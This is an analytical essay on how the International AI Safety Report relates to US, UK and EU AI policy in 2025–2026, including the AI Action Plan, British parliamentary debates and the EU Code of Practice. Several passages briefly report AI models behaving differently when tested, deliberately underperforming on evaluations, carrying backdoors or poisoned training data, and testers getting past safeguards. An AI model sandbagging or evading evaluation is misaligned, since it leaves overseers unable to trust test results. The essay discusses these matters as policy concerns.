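AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown University collection of AI policy documents, dates the plan to 23 July 2025 and notes that it applies mainly to the government, not to private companies. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Most of the plan is about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology. In the introduction, the officials also promise to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing AI and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

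The table sets subjects from the report's 2025 edition beside the labels and proposals in the plan.

| Subject in the 2025 edition | Label in the plan | What the White House proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | "Biosecurity", "national security risks" | Screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; tests of models |
| Cyberattacks | "Critical infrastructure cybersecurity" | A centre for sharing information on threats; tests of models |
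| Fake content | "Synthetic media" | Guidance for courts on faked evidence |
| Job losses | "Empower American workers" | Studies of displacement; retraining |
| Bias | "Ideological bias" | Federal contracts only for developers of "objective" models; removal of diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk guidance |
| Manipulation of public opinion | "Censorship" and "talking points", for Chinese models | Tests of Chinese models; removal of misinformation from the same guidance |
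| Environmental harm | "Radical climate dogma" | Removal of climate change from the same guidance; easier permits for data centres |
| Loss of control | None | Research on "AI control systems", without naming the risk |

The report and the White House disagree most clearly about bias. The report treats biased outputs as an established harm, while the White House uses "bias" in its plan to mean political slant that developers put into their models. The White House doesn't deny that a model can treat groups of people unequally, but it asks NIST to remove related references from a document that companies use voluntarily to manage risk.

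On biological weapons, the plan comes much closer to the report. The report's findings concern help with planning such a weapon, while the White House aimed mainly at a later step, when someone orders the genetic material. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. It also wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which is stricter than anything the plan would require of AI developers. Screening works even if a model's safeguards fail, and the report had found that no combination of safeguards was fully reliable. However, the proposed requirement does not cover buyers without federal funding.

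The cyber proposals in America's AI Action Plan rest on a more hopeful view than the report's. The plan says that AI will help both attackers and defenders, and that operators of critical infrastructure who keep adopting AI defences "can stay ahead of emerging threats". The second edition of the report left open which side would gain more. The plan also prepared for the less hopeful outcome by proposing changes to the government's incident response instructions that would require security officers to consult AI officials. It warned that attackers could corrupt a model's training data, four months before the report's second Key Update covered the same danger. Both documents evidently drew on the same research, so similarities between them do not show that one borrowed from the other.

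The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan did not require developers to hand over models. The plan justified the testing on the grounds that American companies lead in AI, so the dangers in their models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

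Under the July 2025 plan, CAISI was also to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. The second International AI Safety Report warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. The plan predates that warning, but the problem can occur in models from any country, and a testing programme that looks for hidden behaviour mainly in foreign models would miss it in the models that most Americans use.

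The plan's wording is closest to the report's on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," the White House wrote, adding that technologists often cannot explain a particular output. The report's first edition lists the same problem among those where experts agree that progress would help. The plan proposed a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Its stated purpose was to make AI usable in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake". The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, praised this part of the plan and its provisions on weapons and on standards.

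Research on "AI control systems" might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though the plan never mentions that risk. Generals who want dependable systems and scientists who worry about uncontrollable ones will want many of the same experiments. They may disagree about when to stop using a system that nobody can explain, and the plan has no rule for that.

None of the plan's 30 footnotes cites the report. The plan's proposals on biology, cyber security, testing and interpretability match the report, but it does not address loss of control, which the report covers. The missing citation is weaker evidence of a snub than it looks, because the footnotes refer to statutes, executive orders, Vance's speech and federal agency publications. The plan cites no outside science, even for its claims about pathogens and the inner workings of models.

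That result covers the White House and can't be extended to Congress, the Congressional Research Service or NIST, whose staff write longer, more technical documents and have more occasion to cite a scientific review. Congress also had its own assessment to draw on, the report of a bipartisan House task force on AI, published in December 2024, a few weeks before the International AI Safety Report. The House Science Committee (2026) cited the task force's report in its charter for a January 2026 hearing on the plan.

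### The refusal of February 2026

The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, listed every country from the 2025 panel except the United States. Bengio told TIME that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

In Bengio's account, "earlier versions" most naturally means drafts of the 2026 edition, but it could include the previous editions. The first reading would mean that American officials took part in the review and withdrew late. The account is also unclear about what the US withheld. The report has nothing for a government to sign, and the US withheld its name from the list of countries with a nominee.

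The US may have withdrawn from the second edition because officials objected to its content, although that content should have suited the administration better than the first edition's. Officials had seen a text, and their superiors had spent a year attacking "safety" as a frame for policy. The second edition still discusses loss of control, and it describes risk management as mostly voluntary, which someone who expects new rules might take as a hint that they are coming. However, its narrower scope left out bias and environmental impact and kept the cyber and biological risks that CAISI tests for.

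The other explanation is that the US was leaving international arrangements in general, but that doesn't explain why it refused the report and then signed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration less than three weeks later. TIME pointed out that the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The US had also not signed the Paris summit's declaration the year before. The Action Plan says that too many international efforts on AI promote "burdensome regulations", and it names the UN and the OECD, both of which have members on the report's panel. But the International AI Safety Report is non-binding, like the New Delhi declaration, and Brookings read the US signature in New Delhi as possible openness to non-binding cooperation.

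A combination seems more likely than either explanation alone. The administration was willing to join voluntary work on adoption and trade, but it had removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name eight months earlier. Being named in a report with that word in the title would have been awkward, whatever the chapters contained. This is a guess based on the pattern of its decisions. The American comments on the drafts would be better evidence. Many objections to particular passages would favour the first explanation, while a few technical corrections would favour the second.

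The report lost little expertise through the US refusal. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, which had not reviewed the 2025 edition, reviewed this one. The loss was political, because most of the leading developers are American and the government with the most direct authority over them no longer backed the report's evidence about their products.

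### Kratsios's argument in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026), Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit, made the administration's fullest case against a focus on risk. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he did not mention the report but attacked the approach in general, saying that a policy focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, "entrenches incumbents" and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy.

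He did not develop his point about incumbents, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Testing a model, documenting the tests and hiring lawyers cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so the large company can afford them more easily. The large company can also help write the rules. If a government demands proof of safety against dangers nobody has yet seen, it may protect the few companies able to supply that proof.

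He argued that concern about risk gives officials an excuse to centralise control. He said that "in the name of safety" they make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". A state that decides who may build or use a powerful technology could turn that authority against its critics, and an international body would be further from the people affected. He concluded that governance must be local and that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

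He directed the third part at listeners from poorer countries, who made up much of his audience. He said these countries were falling behind in adopting AI just when it mattered most, and he compared AI with nuclear power, a source of abundance that the world had left unrealised for decades out of fear. On this view, excessive caution also harms people, such as the patients and pupils who go without a useful tool, but they are harder to count than the victims of an accident.

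Kratsios favoured rules for particular uses and sectors, and he announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks that protect the public "necessary" to earn people's trust. Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. They disagree with Kratsios about which risks deserve attention before any harm has occurred.

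The report's discussion of loss of control can fairly be called "speculative". The risk depends on capabilities that, according to the report, AI systems did not have, and experts disagree about whether they soon will. The word does not fit the cyber findings well, because they rest partly on real attacks. Biological misuse falls in between, and the administration had accepted the case for acting early on it. Kratsios had signed a plan which warned that AI "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". He could therefore consistently object to which uncertain dangers governments act on, or how they act, but not to acting on uncertain dangers at all.

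The report offers little evidence on whether safety rules favor incumbents. The 2025 edition has a section on market concentration, so Bengio's team shared the worry about a few dominant companies, but the report did not examine how safety rules affect concentration. The effect probably depends on how the rules are written. A duty that applies only to developers of the largest models falls on the incumbents, though it could still discourage a smaller rival from growing. Applying the same duty to every start-up would favor the incumbents, as Kratsios fears.

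His warning about tyranny through central control also has a partial counterpart in the report, which warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The report's concern there is waste, and it does not weigh the political danger of giving governments more control over AI. His examples of "risk-focused obsessions" were climate and equity, but Bengio's team had dropped environmental impact and bias from the edition published seventeen days earlier.

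The claim about developing countries is the weakest of the three, mainly because Kratsios went on to name two barriers that don't come from safety policy. He said the cost of equipment and a shortage of technical skill hold such countries back, in addition to the problems rich countries face. To overcome these barriers, he offered loans, development finance and a corps of volunteers as part of a programme to export American technology. The report's figures support his view of the size of the gap: more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, the report doesn't attribute the gap to caution. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all kept nominees on the panel, which suggests their governments didn't think the exercise was shutting them out.

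The nuclear comparison also gives people who want AI to spread quickly a reason to prevent its first disaster, because much of the fear that held back nuclear power followed accidents such as Chernobyl.

### Testing returns in the spring of 2026

Within three months the administration was reported to be planning to screen frontier models before release, which was close to what it had criticised. On 11 May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Trump to praise the reported plan. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) attributed the urgency to the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, which it said had made the national security risks more specific. The group wanted the government to move beyond voluntary oversight led by the developers.

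CAISI announced agreements with AI companies for "pre-deployment evaluations", which are tests done before a model is released to the public. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called this the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" for understanding frontier AI and what it means for national security. Bengio's team would not dispute this. The agreements still relied on cooperation, and NIST expected them to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

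The change fits the report's findings on cyber and biological risk, but a new model explains it better than a document that officials had declined to endorse in February. The change also exposes CAISI to the problem of models that behave differently when tested, which can mislead evaluators even when they have early access.

Members of Congress were considering whether to make vetting of AI models compulsory. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting and describes two ways to do it. CAISI could decide whether a model was safe enough to release, or licensed private auditors could examine the developers. The second idea appears in draft bills by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give less power to a single federal office, which addresses part of Kratsios's worry about central control.

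In June Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The title of Biden's order had included both "safe" and "secure", but Trump's mentioned only security. The next day a frontier developer published its own proposal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company wanted Congress to turn several state laws into federal law and then override the states. It also wanted a stronger CAISI that would measure "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build better ones. The International AI Safety Report had described the same possibility in February as one way that progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

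## The United Kingdom, which commissioned and runs the report

Britain commissioned the report, hosts its secretariat and holds the copyright, so it is tied to the report more closely than the United States, which could leave by withholding a nominee. British ministers can hardly claim to be unaware of the findings, and their government should have been the most likely to act on them after Paris.

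Britain kept up its practical support. The first full edition lists ten people in the secretariat, eight from AISI and two from Mila. The second lists nine from AISI and five from Mila. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI belongs to, provides what the UK government calls "operational support". In a January 2025 press release, the government described this support without giving a sum and predicted that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety".

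### The search for an international home

Britain promised in that release to run the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term international home. Talks in several forums would inform that choice, including the Network of AI Safety Institutes and the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025.

A year later, the same two institutions produced the second edition under the same chair. Neither its forewords nor its account of how the team worked mentions a new home for the report or a producer for a third edition. The promise had no deadline, so Britain hasn't broken it. AISI and Mila are the most likely to produce a third edition, but only by default.

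Both forums named in 2025 now look like awkward hosts for the report. The UN has set up its own scientific panel, which Bengio's team treats as a complement to the report. The Network of AI Safety Institutes has nine countries and the EU as members. They include the United States, which has left the report's Expert Advisory Panel, but not China, India or Brazil, which nominate people to it.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is its coordinator, so moving the report there would leave it largely under British control.

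### Two ministers on safety, trust and growth

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when the first full edition came out, began his statement in the press release with growth, public services and living standards. He then said that "safety must be baked in from the outset". In the foreword they both signed, he and Clara Chappaz started their argument with safety, saying that people would not adopt AI without it and that it would bring trust.

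Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in the British foreword to the second edition that an up-to-date understanding of AI's capabilities would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. He kept the emphasis on trust and adoption but never used the word "risk", and used "safety" only in the report's title and his own job title. India's minister was less upbeat in the foreword on the next page, which discussed tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and immature risk management.

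Narayan's remarks in Parliament give a fuller picture of his views than his foreword. In December 2025 he told MPs that Britain could not harness AI's opportunities "without ensuring that AI is safe for the British public and businesses", as quoted in *AI Safety* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes debates. But three weeks after the second edition appeared, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, that he welcomed the change of emphasis (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He had just returned from the New Delhi summit, and he called the talks at Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risk, though he also praised that summit as a moment of British leadership. He found it helpful that governments were now discussing harms people already experience, such as dangers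 to children and violence against women and girls.

Narayan, the minister, was glad that governments were talking less about risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but Bengio's team had just narrowed the second edition of the report to those risks.

Narayan did mention the report in the same session, when Lord Rook asked whether Britain was attaching itself to the United States at the expense of work with other countries on AI safety. Narayan replied that Britain had led the launch of the report in India alongside Bengio, and that this showed Britain "remains an important contributor to that conversation globally". He cited the report's existence as evidence of British diplomacy but used none of its content. Under the grading used here, this is a ceremonial mention, as are the two forewords.

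### The refusal in Paris and AISI's new name

Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration on 11 February 2025, thirteen days after publishing the first full edition of the report. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity in it about global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain signed other texts in Paris on sustainability and cyber security.

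Britain's objection about national security puts it closer to the report than the countries that signed the declaration are. Ministers could have cited the report's sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the declaration omits, to explain their refusal, but the spokesperson's statement did not mention the report. The United States also refused to sign, which made it easy to suspect that Britain was following its ally, and citing the report would have helped to answer that suspicion.

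Three days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would work on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Narayan, who wasn't a minister at the time, later gave the committee a second-hand explanation. He said AI increasingly had implications for national security, and the government wanted the institute to keep them in mind. He thought the name might also have helped attract certain kinds of staff. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, treat this renaming and that of the American institute a few months later as part of a wider turn from safety towards innovation and competition.

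The institute continued to host the report's secretariat after its change of name, but it dropped bias as a subject sixteen days after the report's first full edition had devoted a section to it. The report largely dropped the subject a year later, and Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* notes that the 2026 edition touches only briefly on discrimination.

By itself, this sequence is weak evidence that the host influenced the report. The team also dropped copyright and environmental impact, which had nothing to do with AISI's new name, and Bengio says the narrower scope followed extensive consultation. The records of that consultation, particularly any comments from British officials, would settle the question.

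### The missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the government was drafting a bill to address the dangers frontier AI poses to public safety. The idea predates the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, though the report could have strengthened the case for going ahead.

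The government had not opened a consultation on the bill by October 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that month of rumours that it would slip into the new year. He expected a narrow bill anyway, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker complained that the government had promised the rules for that session of Parliament and then stalled. The speaker was concerned about companies, which had to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed without knowing whether any would come.

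Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and the bill still did not appear. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes an alternative bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced without government support. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which he defined as a system able to cause serious damage to UK security. Bills without government support rarely become law, and MPs often use them to put pressure on ministers.

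The delay also helps explain why mentions of the report are hard to find in British policy documents. A consultation paper on frontier AI would have had to set out the dangers the government saw, and the report would have been the obvious source. The government's main strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, came out on 13 January 2025, sixteen days before the first full edition, so it could have used only the interim version. In his introduction to the plan, Kyle described leadership on AI safety as something Britain had already achieved, writing that the country should lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety".

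The government did legislate on narrower harms. In February 2026 Narayan told the committee that ministers had found a possible gap in the Online Safety Act, because some chatbots fell outside it, and were seeking powers to close it. He also described specific criminal liability for developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material. This action matches the report, which lists such material among the established harms, but Narayan did not include the report among the government's reasons. He credited conversations across Parliament and the testimony of bereaved parents.

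The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers broader powers. Elizabeth Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing dated 12 October, that ministers can now make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the powers by that date.

### The case for testing without a law

Narayan explained the government's reasoning to the human rights committee in February. Existing laws on data protection, equality and online safety apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Ministers can regulate a harm better when they can name it specifically, and fixed rules may suit a fast-changing technology badly. Regulators mostly check compliance after a product's release, so the government built AISI to examine models beforehand and help developers reduce the risks. He argued that combining testing before release with enforcement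 afterwards was an appropriate starting point.

He was asked whether AISI should have a basis in law, which would give it duties and powers that a minister could not simply withdraw. He said that the institute's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review. Another argument for his position is that most leading developers are American, and a British law might get less cooperation from them than a good working relationship does.

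The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, gave the government some support. It told the same committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

When the committee questioned Narayan, Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before its release. His only example was a set of conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law. Dame Chi Onwurah asked whether the government had completed a review of gaps in AI regulation. Narayan replied that he had not seen a single review, and that he could speak for his own department but not for others.

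Voluntary access also depends on the goodwill of companies and their home government. In 2026 that government asked developers to withhold models from AISI, then reversed the request.

Narayan's defence rested on testing models before release, but the report's second edition, which he had helped to launch that month, warned that such tests could miss dangerous capabilities. The warning weakens the claim that testing can make up for the lack of any power to stop a release, though it doesn't mean that Britain should stop testing. Onwurah came close to making this point when she mentioned a December 2025 AISI report in which testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Narayan replied that he would never be complacent enough to call himself deeply confident.

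By September Narayan had changed his emphasis, telling Fortune that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He named cyberattacks, biochemical risk and models that go beyond their instructions, all of which the International AI Safety Report covers. He still doubted that any of these threatened human survival. Fortune had asked him about a warning from a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Recent incidents with AI agents explain his change of emphasis better than the report, which was published seven months earlier.

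### How the report was used in Parliament

Birtwistle made the clearest use of the report against the government. In his evidence of 29 October, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he said ministers had announced no plans to deal with the wide range of current risks set out "in their own International AI Safety Report".

The phrase "their own" isn't quite right, since the government does not control the text, but it works as an argument. A minister can dismiss a campaign group's list of risks more easily than one the government paid for and praised in a foreword. Birtwistle's institute also knew the contents because it had reviewed the first full edition.

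The same argument became harder to make three months later, when the second edition left out several of those risks. He could still cite the 2025 edition, but a minister could answer that it had been superseded.

The human rights committee published its conclusions on 14 September 2026. Sobel, who had heard Birtwistle's evidence, was by then its chair. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, so it had little reason to rely on the narrower second edition for most of its subject. It also warned that harms could spread beyond human control. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* traces that warning to an OpenAI security incident in July 2026, and traces the committee's concern about unpredictable models to its witnesses.

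The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for an AI bill covering the whole life of a system and for a single regulator. The committee observed that companies deal with AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. It also wanted Britain to seek to join international declarations on AI safety, although Britain had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Soon afterwards, Britain was absent from a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

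A government spokesperson told the committee in response that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. Sobel thought the government lacked urgency. He said that in a sector moving this fast, waiting to see what happens means noticing growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news story *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. His warning describes one half of the report's evidence dilemma, though he didn't use the term.

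Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, write that the government was expected to reply by 14 November. Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence, states on its page *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

MPs who wanted a neutral introduction to the subject could turn to Rough's briefing. Its online summary covers biased data, cybercrime, biological weapons and the dispute over superintelligence, but does not mention the International AI Safety Report. Rough links to a paper from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, to show that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, though the report would have supported the point equally well. The summary is too short to prove much, but it suggests that the "global handbook" had not become a parliamentary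 researcher's first source.

### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for Growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* on 18 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They argued that good safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. Kyle and Chappaz had made the same argument in January 2025, but the committee concluded that this confidence required a law.

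It listed ten weaknesses:

- no definitions of unacceptable harm or of risk thresholds
- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment
- no compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessment before developers deploy high-risk systems
- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
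- no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment
- weak safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and redress
- weak protection for whistleblowers

Compulsory access, verification and incident reporting would help to fill gaps in evidence that Bengio and colleagues described in February. They wrote that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, that it was unclear how far companies were keeping their voluntary commitments, and that systematic data on how common and how serious AI harms are was lacking. A law of this kind would therefore produce some of the evidence that governments say they are waiting for, which makes it a less uncertain step than a ban or a licence.

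The summary by the Society for Computers and Law does not mention the report and attributes the MPs' findings to their hearings, where former employees of AI companies described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage people from speaking out. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. Unlike the report, witnesses can answer a committee's questions about a particular company.

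The committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training and to block or suspend systems. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. This division is consistent with the report's rule against recommending policy. It would also keep AISI out of enforcement, which might protect the cooperation with developers that Narayan values.

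One of the ten gaps may close sooner. According to Chatham House, Narayan announced in October that the government would consider how to use legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents.

### Burnham, AISI's letter and the G20

Burnham came closest to replying to *Guardrails for Growth* twelve days after it appeared, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. Smout and Piper's *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* reports that he had already acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI advanced. He told the committee that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* identifies his source as a letter from AISI. The institute called itself "highly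 uncertain" but wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The prime minister cited a scientific assessment of loss of control, included its statement of uncertainty and based a policy on it. The report's founders had hoped for this kind of use, but he took the assessment from AISI, the institute that hosts the report's secretariat, rather than from the report.

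The report may matter less to the United Kingdom, which funds it, than to governments that pay nothing for it, because the UK can also turn to AISI for more current advice. AISI could write that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", while the report's second edition rests on evidence published before December 2025. AISI also answers to the British government and can write to the prime minister when he needs advice. Most countries on the report's panel have no institute with comparable access to unreleased models.

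Burnham proposed four safeguards, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. The second and third overlap with the committee's list, but Burnham proposed them as principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He wants G20 leaders to adopt it in Manchester in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would propose technical standards.

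The MPs had asked ministers to publish objectives for the presidency within three months, with named ministers and milestones. They had also warned that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham's principles partly meet the request. The warning still applies, because a compact signed in late 2027 would come more than three years after Labour promised binding rules.

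The compact also needs support from governments that may not want it. The White House has told G20 members to avoid new global rules, according to reports cited by Fortune. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, quotes an unnamed senior figure familiar with the British discussions who thinks Britain will need something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people know what form the compact will take. Politico expected Burnham to begin with private talks when he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

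## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union already had a binding law of the kind that Britain kept postponing. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models from fixed dates. European leaders promised simpler rules throughout 2025, beginning in Paris, where Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for AI. They later delayed or dropped several planned rules but kept the duties that most closely match the report. Lawmakers had agreed on those duties before any edition of the report came out.

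### What the AI Act requires

The strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and companies that use these models. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities at this level if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

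Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quote the four duties in full. Developers must:

- test the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack

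The Act doesn't specify which tests are adequate or how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards will eventually settle both questions, and a code of practice fills the gap until they exist. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

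The Code is voluntary and describes in detail one way to comply with a binding law. A company that refuses to sign it still has all four duties under that law and must find another way to show that it meets them.

### How the Code works

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties into ten commitments. A company first writes a framework for managing risk. For each risk, it works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It also defines tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached, and states which safeguards each tier would require. It must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

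The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company repeats this cycle until every identified risk is acceptable. By the time of release, the company gives the AI Office a document justifying its decision.

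The Code uses both of the report's ways of easing the evidence dilemma, which are agreed triggers for precautions and evidence of safety before release. Its drafters also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, so the EU favours acting early. The report does not recommend for or against acting early, so the EU was not following its advice on this point.

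The Code also covers models that behave differently when tested. It treats a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms as deceptive, and requires testers to use methods that reduce this risk. The report's first Key Update described such behaviour three months later. The American plan of July 2025, by contrast, proposed looking for hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

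A developer that signs the Code still sets its own risk tiers, which British MPs later criticised as a weakness of companies' voluntary frameworks. But it must explain the tiers to a regulator and normally let independent experts test the model. It can skip the independent tests if it searches for qualified testers and finds none, or if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already found safe.

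*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls the Code the world's first major effort to put high-level ideas about AI safety into practice.

### The four risks, and where the list came from

Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks. The table pairs each risk with the closest subject in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report.

| Risk in the Code | Subject in the 2025 edition | Main difference |
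|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Biological and chemical attacks | The Code adds radiological and nuclear dangers, and accidents |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | The Code's definition is wider: people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | The Code concentrates on large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
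| Harmful manipulation | Manipulation of public opinion | The Code also covers attempts to influence a few powerful decision-makers |

The match is close and includes loss of control, which the American plan did not mention. The European Commission also mentioned chemical and biological weapons and loss of control in its press release announcing the Code, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Five months earlier, the EU had signed the Paris summit's statement, which mentions none of these risks.

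The list of risks did not originate with the report. All four were in the first draft of the Code, which appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, about eleven weeks before the report's first full edition. The interim report was available by then, but negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the interim report. Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, already mentions weapons of these kinds, offensive cyber capabilities, disinformation and problems of control.

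The interim report may still have affected the Code's wording. Its headings included "cyber offence" and "dual use science risks", and the first draft of the Code uses both phrases. Neither is rare in writing about AI policy, so this is only a hint. The different use of the central term, "systemic risks", is evidence against this. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains that the report treats systemic risks as one of three categories, beside malicious use and malfunctions. The report puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, while EU law counts both as systemic risks, so anyone who borrowed the report's list would have had to rearrange it.

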